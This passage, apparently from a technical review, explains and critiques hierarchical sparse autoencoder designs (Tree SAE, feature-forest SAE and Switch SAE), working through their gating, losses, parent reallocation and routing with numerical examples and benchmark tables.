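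The researchers still chose the tree by trial and error. For the image patches, they tried 21 shapes and kept the one that did best on held-out data. They acknowledged that dictionary learning, unlike some Bayesian methods, has no mechanism of its own for selecting the shape. In the Bayesian model from *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (2007), each document follows a path down a tree with unlimited branches, and the data determine which branches are used. *Nested Dictionary Learning for Hierarchical Organization of Imagery and Text* (2012) combined this kind of model with dictionary learning and inferred both the depth and the width of the tree. Learning the tree's shape is therefore not new, but the Tree SAE has to do it for tens of thousands of latents during ordinary gradient training.

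### Layers, parents and a recursive gate

Cao and colleagues divide the dictionary into groups of latents that they call privilege layers, which are unrelated to the layers of the language model. Their main autoencoders have 24,576 latents and take activations from the fifth layer of GPT-2 small as input. The version with two privilege layers has 6,144 latents in layer 1 and 18,432 in layer 2. The version with four has 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 latents in layers 1 to 4.

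Each layer has an allocation vector, a list that gives the parent of every latent in the layer. The parent can be in any earlier layer, so a latent in layer 4 may sit directly beneath one in layer 1. Above layer 1 is an imaginary root that is always active, and a latent whose parent is the root can fire freely. Writing $\pi(i)$ for the parent of latent $i$, the gate is

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } \pi(i) \text{ is the root} \\ z_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,z_{\pi(i)}^* > 0\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

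The parent's value on the right-hand side is its value after gating, so the rule is recursive. If "corgi" is beneath "dog" and "dog" is beneath "animal", an inactive "animal" sets "dog" to zero, which sets "corgi" to zero, however strong the evidence for a corgi in the text. One missed detection near the top of the tree can therefore set a whole branch to zero.

Unlike in the H-SAE, the children read the whole activation and write to the whole space instead of using a small subspace for each parent, and several children of one parent can fire together. The number of active latents is set for each layer rather than for each parent. At a total L0 of 32, the two-layer model allows 26 active latents in layer 1 and 6 in layer 2, and the four-layer model allows 21, 5, 4 and 2. Cao and colleagues got these numbers by measuring how many latents fired in each part of the dictionary in Matryoshka autoencoders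 with the same layer sizes, then rounding the averages. Anyone building a Tree SAE for another model has to make a similar measurement or guess the split.

Cao and colleagues define latent values by applying TopK before the gate. TopK can therefore select a "corgi" latent as one of the six in layer 2, only for the gate to set it to zero because its parent, "dog", is inactive. No other latent takes its place, so the number of active latents would fall below the nominal L0. An implementation could avoid this by applying the gate first, so that TopK selects only from latents with active parents.

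### A nested-prefix loss with a gate

Let $\hat{x}_t$ be the part of the reconstruction that comes from layer $t$. The reconstruction loss for a model with $L$ layers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recons}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t - x \Big\|_2^2$$

Layer 1 alone must reconstruct the activation, layers 1 and 2 must reconstruct it together, and so on. This is the nested-prefix loss of Bussmann and colleagues with fixed prefix lengths, which are 1,536, 4,608, 13,824 and 24,576 in the four-layer model. All the terms have equal weight, unlike in the H-SAE. The Tree SAE adds the gate, the allocation of parents and a separate TopK for each layer to a Matryoshka autoencoder.

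To see how much each part contributes, suppose an activation has three perpendicular components: 0.9 for "animal", 0.6 for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, and 0.4 for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The model has three layers with one latent in each. If all three latents fire correctly, the squared errors after each layer are 0.52, 0.16 and 0. With absorption, "animal" doesn't fire and the decoder vector of "dog" supplies its component instead, so the errors are 1.33, 0.16 and 0. But if "dog" and "corgi" are gated, they can't fire when "animal" doesn't, and the error is 1.33 after every layer.

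| | Ordinary loss | Multi-level loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three latents fire | 0 | 0.68 |
| "Dog" absorbs "animal", no gate | 0 | 1.49 |
| "Animal" silent, with gate | 1.33 | 3.99 |

The ordinary loss does not penalize absorption, but adding either the gate or the multi-level loss is enough to make training penalize it. Using one leaves less absorption for the other to prevent, which may be why Tree SAEs and Matryoshka autoencoders have similar absorption scores.

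The Tree SAE also has an extra loss against dead latents, based on that of Gao and colleagues. Each layer has its own version, in which the dead latents of layer $l$ are trained to reconstruct what layers 1 to $l$ leave unexplained. *SynthSAEBench* does the same for the prefixes of a Matryoshka autoencoder, so that a dead latent in the first prefix learns from the large error that this prefix leaves rather than the small error of the full dictionary. This improved the Matryoshka autoencoder's results, especially at low L0, so this part of the design doesn't depend on a tree.

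A tree complicates training dead latents to reconstruct the error, because the formula doesn't show whether the gate applies to them during this step. If it doesn't, a dead child could learn a direction that is useful only on tokens where its parent is inactive, and it would then remain dead in normal operation.

### Why the loss pulls a parent towards its child's concept

The gate allows unrelated pairs, because a parent can be active while contributing almost nothing to the reconstruction. Cao and colleagues' reconstruction condition is that the decoder vectors of both parent and child point towards the child's concept. They argue that the multi-level loss and the gate together encourage this.

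Their argument considers one parent, one child and an activation that contains only the child's concept, a vector $v$ of length one. The decoder vectors $d_p$ and $d_c$ also have length one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values of the parent and the child. The two losses to compare are

$$L_{\mathrm{multi}} = \|\alpha d_p - v\|_2^2 + \|\alpha d_p + \beta d_c - v\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{ord}} = \|\alpha d_p + \beta d_c - v\|_2^2$$

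Three dot products describe how the vectors are arranged. $S_p = d_p \cdot v$ measures how closely the parent points towards the concept, $S_c = d_c \cdot v$ does the same for the child, and $\rho = d_p \cdot d_c$ is the overlap between parent and child. Cao and colleagues substitute the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimize each loss and drop all terms in $\rho^2$, which leaves

$$L_{\mathrm{multi}} \approx 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2 + 2\rho S_p S_c, \qquad L_{\mathrm{ord}} \approx 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 + 2\rho S_p S_c$$

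Suppose the overlap is zero, the child matches the concept exactly ($S_c = 1$) and the parent is unrelated to it ($S_p = 0$). The ordinary loss is then 0, because the child reconstructs the whole concept. The multi-level loss is 1, because its first term leaves out the child and the parent alone can't reconstruct any of the concept. Training can reduce that term only by turning the parent towards $v$. If parent and child contribute equally, each with a dot product of about 0.71, the multi-level loss falls to 0.5 while the ordinary loss stays at 0.

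The multi-level loss keeps falling from there until it reaches 0 at $S_p = 1$, where the parent has taken over the child's concept completely and the child has nothing to add. Cao and colleagues allow for this outcome, stating in their proposition that training leads either to a pair whose vectors both align with the concept or to a parent that learns the concept directly. But in their simplified setting the takeover is the only true minimum, since the first term can't be zero for any other parent. If "dog" had "corgi" as its only child, and the data contained no other dogs, the loss would turn "dog" into a second "corgi" latent.

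In a real model, the parent's other children probably prevent this. Suppose "corgi" is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "greyhound" is $(0.8, -0.6)$, equally common and both under the same parent. If the parent points along the first axis, the direction the breeds share, it leaves an error of 0.36 on each, or 0.72 in total. If it points exactly at "corgi", it leaves no error on corgis but 0.92 on greyhounds. In both cases the children can supply the rest, so the second term of the loss is zero and the shared direction gives the lower loss. The combined effect of the children is therefore to move the parent towards what they have in common, which is what a parent should represent. This extends Cao and colleagues' argument, and it works only if the parent has several children whose concepts resemble one another.

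The proof also assumes that the activation contains a single concept, whereas a real one contains dozens. Its latents use a plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, instead of TopK, so any number of them can fire at once. The approximation needs $\rho$ to be small. Cao and colleagues measured its average size over all pairs in which the parent fires whenever the child does, and got 0.044 in a two-layer Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK autoencoder. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The parents and children are thus close to perpendicular, but the averages include pairs with unrelated meanings, so they are weak evidence about the related ones.

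An unrelated parent minimizes the loss at $\alpha = 0$, but a parent with a value of zero would switch its child off. The parent can avoid this by firing at a tiny positive value, which keeps the gate open and barely affects the reconstruction. Cao and colleagues found an example in one of their Tree SAEs, where a parent for expressions of time fired weakly on political words such as "Republican" so that its child could detect them. The multi-level loss penalizes unrelated parents more than the ordinary loss does, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some survive training.

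Training also doesn't necessarily reach the lowest point of a loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained flat autoencoders with an L1 penalty on artificial data in which some features occurred only together with a parent feature. In theory, for the two-feature case, the loss is lowest when an autoencoder merges such a pair. Yet none of 200 trained autoencoders contained a merged pair by Plascencia's criterion, and none recovered all 256 true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents matched no true feature. The experiment didn't use TopK, gates or any loss against dead latents, so it doesn't refute the argument by Cao and colleagues, but it does show that their result about the loss needs support from measurements on trained models.

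### Giving dead children a new parent

The extra loss against dead latents can change a child's vectors, but it can't move the child from an inactive parent to another one. Cao and colleagues therefore pause training periodically to recalculate how many children each parent should have.

A parent's capacity, $C_p$, is the total training loss on all the tokens where it fires. It is high if the parent fires often or if the reconstruction is poor when it fires. If the parent has $k_p$ children, each child's payoff is $C_p / k_p$, a rough measure of how much that child could learn. The aim is to divide the children among the parents so that the lowest payoff of any child is as high as possible.

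A greedy procedure solves this exactly. It places one child at a time, always with the parent that would offer the highest payoff after receiving it. Suppose three parents have capacities of 12, 6 and 3, and there are four children to place:

1. The possible payoffs are 12, 6 and 3, so the first child goes to parent A.
2. A second child would bring A's payoff down to $12/2 = 6$, which ties with B's 6. Say A gets it.
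3. A third child would bring A's payoff down to $12/3 = 4$, so B gets this one at 6.
4. A offers 4, B offers $6/2 = 3$ and C offers 3, so A gets the last child.

The result is 3, 1 and 0 children, with a lowest payoff of 4. Giving each parent at least one child, as in 2, 1 and 1, would reduce the lowest payoff to 3. Cao and colleagues prove that a lowest payoff of $\tau$ is possible exactly when the rounded-down values of $C_p/\tau$ for all parents add up to at least the number of children. At $\tau = 4$ the sum is $3 + 1 + 0 = 4$, just enough, and at any higher $\tau$ it is at most 3. Many parliaments use the same calculation, known as the D'Hondt method, to divide seats among parties, with votes in place of capacities.

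These numbers are only targets. The algorithm then moves only latents that have not fired in 10 million tokens, assigning each to the first suitable parent it finds with fewer living children than its target. A latent can be a parent only if it fires at least once per 50,000 tokens on average, because Cao and colleagues consider rarer latents too specific to divide further. A parent at this limit fires about 200 times in 10 million tokens, so a child must fire on at least one of those occasions to count as alive.

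Reallocation doesn't check whether a dead latent's decoder vector resembles that of its new parent. A live "corgi" latent under "vehicle" would stay there even if "dog" had room for another child. A dead latent has little meaning to match anyway, and acquires one after the move by learning from the tokens on which its new parent fires. The tree is learned in the sense that training determines how many children each parent has and moves dead latents from unproductive parents to other ones.

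The capacity measure also favours the kind of parent that Cao and colleagues warn about. If the loss per token were the same everywhere, a latent firing on 20% of tokens would get 200 children for every one given to a latent firing on 0.1%. One of their four-layer Tree SAEs has a latent that fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Placing a child under it helps keep the child alive, since the parent is often active, but gives no information about what the child means. Dividing the capacity by the number of firings would remove this bias but weaken the protection against dead latents.

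The resulting trees can still be sensible. In one example, the children of a broad latent separate company names from its other uses, and deeper layers divide the cases further. Children of the same parent also fire together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that they represent different things. The figure is less impressive given how sparse the layers are. In the two-layer model at an L0 of 32, at most 6 of the 18,432 latents in layer 2 fire on a token, so most pairs would rarely fire together whether or not they shared a parent.

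### Dead latents and the move to the root

Training lasts 500 million tokens, or just under 100,000 steps. The first reallocation comes after 3,000 steps. Cao and colleagues then increase the interval "by two" after each reallocation, up to a maximum of 10,000 steps. They presumably mean that the interval doubles, since adding two steps at a time would never bring it near the maximum. If so, about six reallocations happen in the first half of training. At around step 50,000, all latents still dead move to the root, where they can fire without a parent.

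To measure the effect of reallocation, Cao and colleagues trained a four-layer Tree SAE at an L0 of 32 with and without it. They chose this setting because dead latents are hardest to avoid there. Without reallocation, about 740 of the 9,216 latents in layer 3 (8%) were dead, and the dead latents in layer 2 disappeared only by the end of training. With reallocation, almost no latents in any layer were dead from step 40,000 onward. The scheduled move to the root came later, so it can't explain the result. The number of dead latents also dropped sharply after each reallocation.

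Yet Cao and colleagues list a high number of dead latents as the first limitation of their model, and blame the tree's rigid structure. The near-zero rate comes from the reallocation experiment, in which both versions used the extra loss against dead latents in every layer. The main models use it only in layer 1, because this improved reconstruction, although it left more latents dead. The near-zero rate therefore shows what reallocation can achieve when combined with the extra loss in every layer. It doesn't apply to the models in the paper's main comparisons, for which Cao and colleagues give no rate. For other language models, such as Gemma 2 2B, they suggest that a weaker extra loss in all layers may work better.

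Moving unplaced latents to the root improves reconstruction and reduces the number of dead latents, but it does so by removing their gate. These latents still have a parent in the tree, but the root is always active, so the rule that a latent can fire only with its parent doesn't restrict them. The finished model is therefore partly a hierarchy and partly an ordinary flat dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, Cao and colleagues also found it useful to reserve a set number of places beneath the root in advance, which makes the flat part larger from the start.

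These free latents can also bring absorption back, since only the nested-prefix loss discourages it, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Cao and colleagues do not report how many latents sit directly beneath the root in each layer, which would show how much of the dictionary the gate still covers.

The H-SAE leaves every latent with a parent, even if the two have nothing in common. Moving such a latent to the root at least avoids recording a false relationship. Cao and colleagues doubt that a better allocation algorithm would solve the underlying problem and suggest a soft gate instead. This gate could reduce a child's value when its parent is weakly active without cutting it to zero, so the child would keep learning even while its parent is inactive. However, a child could then fire without its parent.

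## Linking separate dictionaries into a feature forest without a gate

The feature-forest SAE of Luo and colleagues links latents without gating them. It consists of four sparse autoencoders with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, trained together on the same activations. Each autoencoder reconstructs the whole activation by itself. A latent in any of the three larger dictionaries can have one parent in the next smaller dictionary, or none. The links form many separate trees, so Luo and colleagues call the result a forest.

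In the H-SAE, "corgi" only needs to represent the detail $c$ that sets corgis apart from other dogs. In the forest, "dog" and "corgi" belong to different autoencoders, so "corgi" must also represent the "dog" direction $d$, and its decoder vector points along $d + c$. The separation also removes any benefit from turning "dog" off when "corgi" fires, because the dictionary containing "dog" would then reconstruct the input less accurately. Only another latent in that same dictionary can absorb "dog".

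The nested prefixes of Bussmann and colleagues protect broad latents in a similar way, but in their method the larger dictionary contains the smaller one. The forest's dictionaries, which have 30,720 latents in total, share none, so a concept that is useful at every scale may need a latent in each.

### The JumpReLU activation rule

All four autoencoders use JumpReLU instead of TopK. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced it for sparse autoencoders. For an encoder value $u$ and a threshold $\theta > 0$, the rule is

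$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,u > \theta\,]$$

A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other value becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.3, a value of 1.0 stays at 1.0 and a value of 0.28 becomes 0. A plain ReLU would keep the 0.28. Subtracting 0.3 from every value before the ReLU would remove the 0.28, but would also reduce the 1.0 to 0.7.

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input. JumpReLU instead compares each latent with its own learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies from input to input. To keep the average number low, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a penalty of $\lambda$ for every active latent, regardless of its value.

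The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually affects neither which latents fire nor how strongly, so the gradient on any single input is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change, because raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off on the few inputs whose values were just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from inputs whose values lie in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises if firing on those inputs reduces the reconstruction error by less than $\lambda$ on average, and falls if it reduces the error by more.

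Luo and colleagues adjust each dictionary's sparsity penalty during training to keep about 50 latents active. The autoencoders they trained separately as baselines end up within 0.2 of the same L0, so differences in sparsity can't explain the results below.

### Matching a parent to the sum of its children

The main link between the dictionaries is a constraint loss that pushes each parent's output towards the sum of its children's outputs. A latent's output is its value times its decoder vector. Measured as a squared distance, the mismatch for a parent $p$ with the set of children $C(p)$ is

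$$\Big\| z_p d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} z_c d_c \Big\|_2^2$$

Suppose activations have two entries, one for what all dogs share and one that is positive for corgis and negative for greyhounds. The smaller dictionary contains "dog", with decoder vector $(1, 0)$. The larger one contains the child latents "corgi", with $(0.8, 0.6)$, and "greyhound", with $(0.8, -0.6)$. Each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, and each latent has a threshold of 0.3.

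A text about a corgi gives $x = (0.8,\ 0.6)$. The encoder values are 0.8 for "dog", 1.0 for "corgi" and 0.28 for "greyhound", which falls below its threshold and becomes zero. The output of "dog" is $(0.8, 0)$ and the children's outputs add up to $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the mismatch is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The constraint loss would be higher if only one of the two levels fired:

| Latents firing on the corgi text | Mismatch |
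|---|---|
| "Dog" and "corgi" | 0.36 |
| "Dog" only | 0.64 |
| "Corgi" only | 1.00 |

Training therefore favours parents and children that fire together, and penalizes a silent parent more than a silent child in this case.

The remaining 0.36 comes from the detail that makes "corgi" a useful child. It can disappear only if "corgi" loses that detail or "dog" becomes another "corgi" latent, and either change would hurt reconstruction in one of the dictionaries. The constraint loss and the reconstruction loss therefore conflict whenever a child is more specific than its parent. This may be why, in Luo and colleagues' tests, a large weight on the constraint lowered the variance explained.

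A parent with only one child is a worse case, because a child that exactly copied its parent would have zero mismatch and satisfy the constraint without any hierarchy.

### Replacing a parent with its children

The second mechanism operates during training, when Luo and colleagues occasionally, at random, replace a parent's output in its dictionary's reconstruction with the sum of its children's outputs. The children's outputs then have to substitute for the parent's, even though the children belong to a different dictionary.

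On the corgi text, "dog" alone leaves a reconstruction error of 0.36. Replacing it with "corgi" reduces the error to 0, since the extra detail is correct for this input. Unlike the constraint loss, the replacement doesn't penalize a child for being more specific, as long as the detail improves the reconstruction. But if neither child fires, the replacement deletes "dog" and the error rises to 1. Frequent replacements therefore add noise to training, and Luo and colleagues found that replacing features too often reduces reconstruction quality.

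The printed formula for this step appears to have the probabilities reversed. Taken literally, it would replace a parent with its children 95% of the time at a replacement rate of 5%, and always at a rate of zero. But Luo and colleagues state that setting both the replacement rate and the constraint weight to zero turns the forest into independent autoencoders, which is true only if a rate of zero means no replacement. They also describe high rates as the noisy ones. An implementation should therefore use the children with a probability equal to the rate.

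### Reassigning parents by similarity

Both mechanisms require links between child and parent latents, which Luo and colleagues update every 5,000 steps. Each latent's parent is the latent in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder vector, but the 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Training uses 100 million activations in batches of 1,024, so one pass takes about 98,000 steps, enough for 19 updates.

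The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues reassigns only dead latents, regardless of their similarity to the new parent. In the forest, a live "corgi" latent that starts under "vehicle" can move to "dog" as soon as its encoder vector is closer to that of "dog" than to that of "vehicle". A wrong link also does less harm in the forest, since it can't stop the child from activating.

Luo and colleagues tried two other measures of similarity, the cosine similarity of decoder vectors and the rate at which latents fire together. All three measures gave nearly the same consistency between parents and children, so they chose encoder vectors, which take the least computation to compare. The agreement also suggests that related latents in these dictionaries tend to be similar on all three measures.

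The sizes of the dictionaries limit how much the trees can branch. The three larger dictionaries have 28,672 latents, of which 80%, or about 22,900, have a parent. The three smaller ones have 14,336 possible parents, so the average is 1.6 children each. If some parents have four or five children, many others must have one or none, so the single-child problem matters. Luo and colleagues found that root latents with several children scored 2.49% higher on automated interpretability than roots with only one. This would fit the idea that some single-child links are just copies, though they don't test it.

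The published trees show the design at its best. In one, a latent for references to time has a child for daily timescales and another for longer ones. The daily child has latents beneath it for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as morning and afternoon. Another tree starts with a latent for writing and language and divides into latents for the act of writing, the act of reading, written material and text content. As in the H-SAE's examples, the links mix several relations, since reading is not a kind of writing. Luo and colleagues caution that their labels simplify what the latents respond to and that counterexamples may exist.

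### What each mechanism contributes

To test the mechanisms, Luo and colleagues predict whether each parent fires by taking a logical OR over its children, so a parent counts as active if at least one child is. They then count the disagreements between the predicted and real patterns (the Hamming distance). The count rises by one if "dog" fires but none of its children do, or if "royalty" doesn't fire but its child "queen" does.

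The table shows the results on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three variants that use different rules for the tree. The baseline is a set of separately trained autoencoders whose latents were linked afterwards by the same similarity rule.

| Version | Hamming distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders, linked afterwards | 36.1 |
| Without the constraint loss | 29.7 |
| Without replacement | 22.2 |
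| Parents fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| Every latent must have a parent | 24.0 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Full design | 21.3 |

The constraint loss accounts for most of the reduction in distance. Removing it raises the distance by 8.4, while removing the replacement raises it by only 0.9. The replacement adds little once the constraint is in place, although Luo and colleagues describe both mechanisms as essential. Used alone, the replacement helps more, lowering the distance from 36.1 to 29.7. The two mechanisms seem to solve largely the same problem, so a first version could reasonably leave out the replacement.

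The constraint's benefit is less surprising than the size of the drop suggests, because the loss trains the model on something close to the test. A parent whose output equals the sum of its children's outputs will usually be active exactly when one of them is. A good hierarchy would score above zero, because "dog" should fire on a text about a dog of no stated breed, when no breed latent fires. A forest in which each parent copies its only child would score a perfect zero. The distance therefore measures how well the two levels agree, and it can't replace a test of whether their meanings are related.

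The three variants of the tree are harder to interpret. Fixing the parents early still achieves most of the improvement over separate autoencoders, so the latents adapt well to fixed links. The result for mandatory parents supports leaving some latents unassigned, but including the weakest 20% also adds poor predictors to the OR, which could raise the distance even if training were just as good. Luo and colleagues suggest, based on the result for two children, that language models naturally divide concepts into more than two parts. However, the difference is only 1.5, and the limit probably leaves some children with a less similar parent. Each dictionary has twice as many latents as the one above, so the parents have only 1.25 places for every latent that needs one.

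The forest also improves on separate autoencoders at other layers and in another model. At a target L0 of 50, the distance fell from 34.6 to 23.2 on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, from 30.6 to 19.4 on layer 20, and from 46.4 to 28.7 on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B. The distance also grows with the number of active latents, so distances are comparable only at equal L0. On layer 13, separate autoencoders scored 61.9 at an L0 of 80, while the forest scored 36.2, about the same as separate autoencoders at an L0 of 50.

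### Feature quality at each level

Linking the dictionaries could make each of them worse as an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Luo and colleagues checked for this with SAEBench, treating each level of the forest as a separate model. They report three measures besides those described earlier. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a known concept on only the five most useful latents. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off 20 latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should predict profession.

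Each cell gives the forest first and the separately trained autoencoder second, and higher is better throughout.

| Latents | Variance explained | Absorption score | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.612 / 0.613 | 0.983 / 0.988 | 0.807 / 0.813 | 0.521 / 0.539 | 0.272 / 0.245 | 0.868 / 0.863 |
| 4,096 | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.981 / 0.974 | 0.814 / 0.829 | 0.582 / 0.609 | 0.286 / 0.302 | 0.873 / 0.879 |
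| 8,192 | 0.685 / 0.684 | 0.951 / 0.901 | 0.859 / 0.854 | 0.627 / 0.627 | 0.314 / 0.320 | 0.874 / 0.862 |
| 16,384 | 0.710 / 0.712 | 0.922 / 0.844 | 0.869 / 0.861 | 0.654 / 0.661 | 0.324 / 0.338 | 0.873 / 0.855 |

The forest and the separate autoencoders reconstruct about equally well, with differences of at most 0.002. The forest scores slightly higher on sparse probing at three of the four sizes and slightly lower on spurious correlation removal at three. On automated interpretability, the separate autoencoders score higher at the two smaller sizes and the forest scores higher at the two larger ones. Most of these gaps are around 0.01 or 0.02, and the table doesn't report the spread across training runs, so they are best treated as ties. RAVEL may be an exception, because the forest scores lower at three sizes and ties at the fourth.

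The clear difference is in absorption. At 16,384 latents, the forest scores 0.922 against 0.844, which halves the amount of absorption (one minus the score) from 0.156 to 0.078. Absorption also halves at 8,192 latents, but there is little to remove at the two smallest sizes.

Luo and colleagues did not design the forest to reduce absorption, and it isn't obvious why it does. Small dictionaries absorb less, so a "starts with S" latent in one of them probably fires on "short". The constraint loss pushes its children in the larger dictionary to produce a similar output on that token. If the larger dictionary's own "starts with S" latent is the only child, it has to fire too. But if the "short" latent is also a child, it can satisfy much of the constraint without its sibling firing. So the constraint discourages absorption only in some cases. Luo and colleagues point out that Matryoshka autoencoders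 show the same benefit. Their baselines are all separately trained autoencoders, so the table can't show whether the forest reduces absorption more than nested-prefix training does.

### A child without its parent

Grandien and colleagues require full activation coverage of any hierarchy of general and specific concepts. In the forest, coverage depends on how well training succeeds, and on layer 13 the parent was active for about 77% of a child's firings. Misses can also accumulate across levels. If each of the three links from the finest dictionary to the coarsest held 77% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be active for about 46% of the finest latent's firings.

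This matters most to someone who works down a tree from the top. Collecting all texts on which "dog" fires and then looking at its children would miss every corgi text on which "dog" is silent. Switching off "dog" to suppress the concept would leave "corgi" active in the larger dictionary. A gate would prevent both problems, because no descendant of "dog" could fire unless "dog" did.

The constraint loss takes into account how strongly latents fire, unlike the binary gates of the H-SAE and Tree SAE. This matters for what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which a parent keeps firing but weakens as its children strengthen. In the forest, the loss increases when a parent's output is too weak to match its children's, so training encourages their strengths to rise and fall together.

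A child in the forest also keeps training when its parent is inactive, which avoids one cause of the Tree SAE's dead latents. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the remaining mismatches come from their method or from activations that are not hierarchical. If the activations are responsible, a gate would only turn the child off on the mismatched inputs, without making the concepts more hierarchical.

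## Routing each activation to one expert dictionary

The Switch SAE runs only one of its expert dictionaries on each activation, whereas the feature-forest SAE runs all four of its dictionaries. Mudide and colleagues wanted to save computation because they expect future language models to need autoencoders with billions of latents. The split into experts resembles the top level of a tree, which raises the question of whether an expert can serve as a parent.

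### Why the encoder costs the most

A training step for a sparse autoencoder has six main calculations: running the encoder, running the decoder, and computing gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latent values and the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Gao and colleagues speed up five of the six, mostly by skipping inactive latents, which in theory makes training up to six times faster. Running the encoder can't skip any latents, because TopK has to compare all their values to find the $k$ largest. The encoder therefore accounts for much of the remaining computation, and the values it produces take up much of the memory.

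Even for a small model, the encoder takes far more computation than the decoder. With 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, the encoder performs $768 \times 24{,}576$, or about 19 million, multiplications per activation. At $k = 32$, the decoder performs only $768 \times 32$, or about 25,000. For a batch of 8,192 activations, the encoder produces about 200 million latent values, and TopK sets nearly all of them to zero.

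Dividing the same latents equally among $N$ experts and running only one reduces both the encoder's work and the number of values in memory by a factor of $N$. The router adds one dot product per expert. With 24,576 latents and 16 experts, this is negligible, since each activation requires 1,536 dot products for the latents and 16 for the router. With 128 experts, each activation requires 192 for the latents and 128 for the router. The total of 320 is about 77 times smaller than the 24,576 needed without routing. Mudide and colleagues report a reduction of up to 128-fold, which ignores the router. Using still more experts would hardly help at this width, because the router would soon add more dot products than the smaller experts remove.

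### Choosing an expert and training the router

The router is a single matrix with one row for each expert. For an activation $x$, the Switch SAE computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\mathrm{router}}(x - b_{\mathrm{router}})\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

$$E_i(x) = W_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\,x\big), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

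The softmax turns the router's scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Only the expert with the highest probability, $i^*$, processes the activation, as an ordinary TopK autoencoder would. The model then multiplies that expert's output by its probability and adds the offset.

This multiplication makes the router trainable. A small change in the router's weights usually doesn't change which expert ranks first, so the choice alone would give the router no gradient. Multiplying by the probability makes the reconstruction vary smoothly with those weights.

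Suppose the offset is zero, the activation is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, and the chosen expert reconstructs it perfectly but has a probability of 0.6. The model's output is 60% of the right length, and the squared error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. At a probability of 0.7 the error would be 0.09, so training raises this expert's probability. If the expert had instead returned $(0.6,\ -0.8)$, perpendicular to the activation, the error would be 1.36 at a probability of 0.6 and 1.49 at 0.7. Training would then lower the probability, and the router might choose another expert next time.

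The router therefore learns only from the expert it picked, not from how another expert would have done on the same example. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, found that choosing one expert was enough for a router to learn something useful, though language-model researchers had previously thought it needed to compare at least two. They replaced feed-forward layers in a language model with sets of experts and sent each token to a single expert, which worked better than sending it to two for the same amount of computation. Mudide and colleagues took their routing method and its training loss from this work.

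Each latent contributes its value times the router's probability to the reconstruction, so a value of 1.0 can contribute 0.9 on one input and 0.5 on another. An expert can learn larger latent values to compensate for a typical probability below 1, but it can't correct for variation between inputs. Comparing how strongly a latent contributes to two texts therefore requires multiplying its values by the router's probabilities first.

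### Keeping every expert in use

A router can end up sending most activations to a few experts. An expert that receives no activations gets no training, so it stays bad at reconstruction and the router keeps choosing others. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows the effect on loss in a toy model with two features and three experts. Three trained copies of the model differed only in their initial weights. One copy sent every input to the same expert and ended with a loss of 0.08, while another spread the inputs over all three experts and reached 0.025.

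Mudide and colleagues discourage this with a load-balancing loss, which they add to the reconstruction error with an adjustable weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of activations in the batch that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives that expert over the batch. If the router uses two experts evenly, so that both fractions and both average probabilities are 0.5, the loss is $2 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 1$. If it sends every activation to the first expert with an average probability of 0.9, the loss is $2 \times (1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1) = 1.8$.

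The fractions are counts and have no gradient, so training can lower the loss only through the probabilities. In the second case, training lowers the first expert's probability until some activations switch to the other expert. When the experts are used exactly equally, the loss is 1 whatever probabilities the router assigns, because the average probabilities always add up to 1. The loss therefore doesn't stop the router from giving its chosen expert a probability near 1 on each input.

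Both papers describe even use of the experts as the minimum of this loss, which isn't quite true. Suppose the router sends 60% of activations to the first expert with a probability of 0.51, and the other 40% to the second with 0.99. The average probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69, so the loss is $2 \times (0.6 \times 0.31 + 0.4 \times 0.69) \approx 0.92$, which is lower than the value of 1 for even use. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the load is balanced, so anyone training a Switch SAE should track the fraction of activations sent to each expert.

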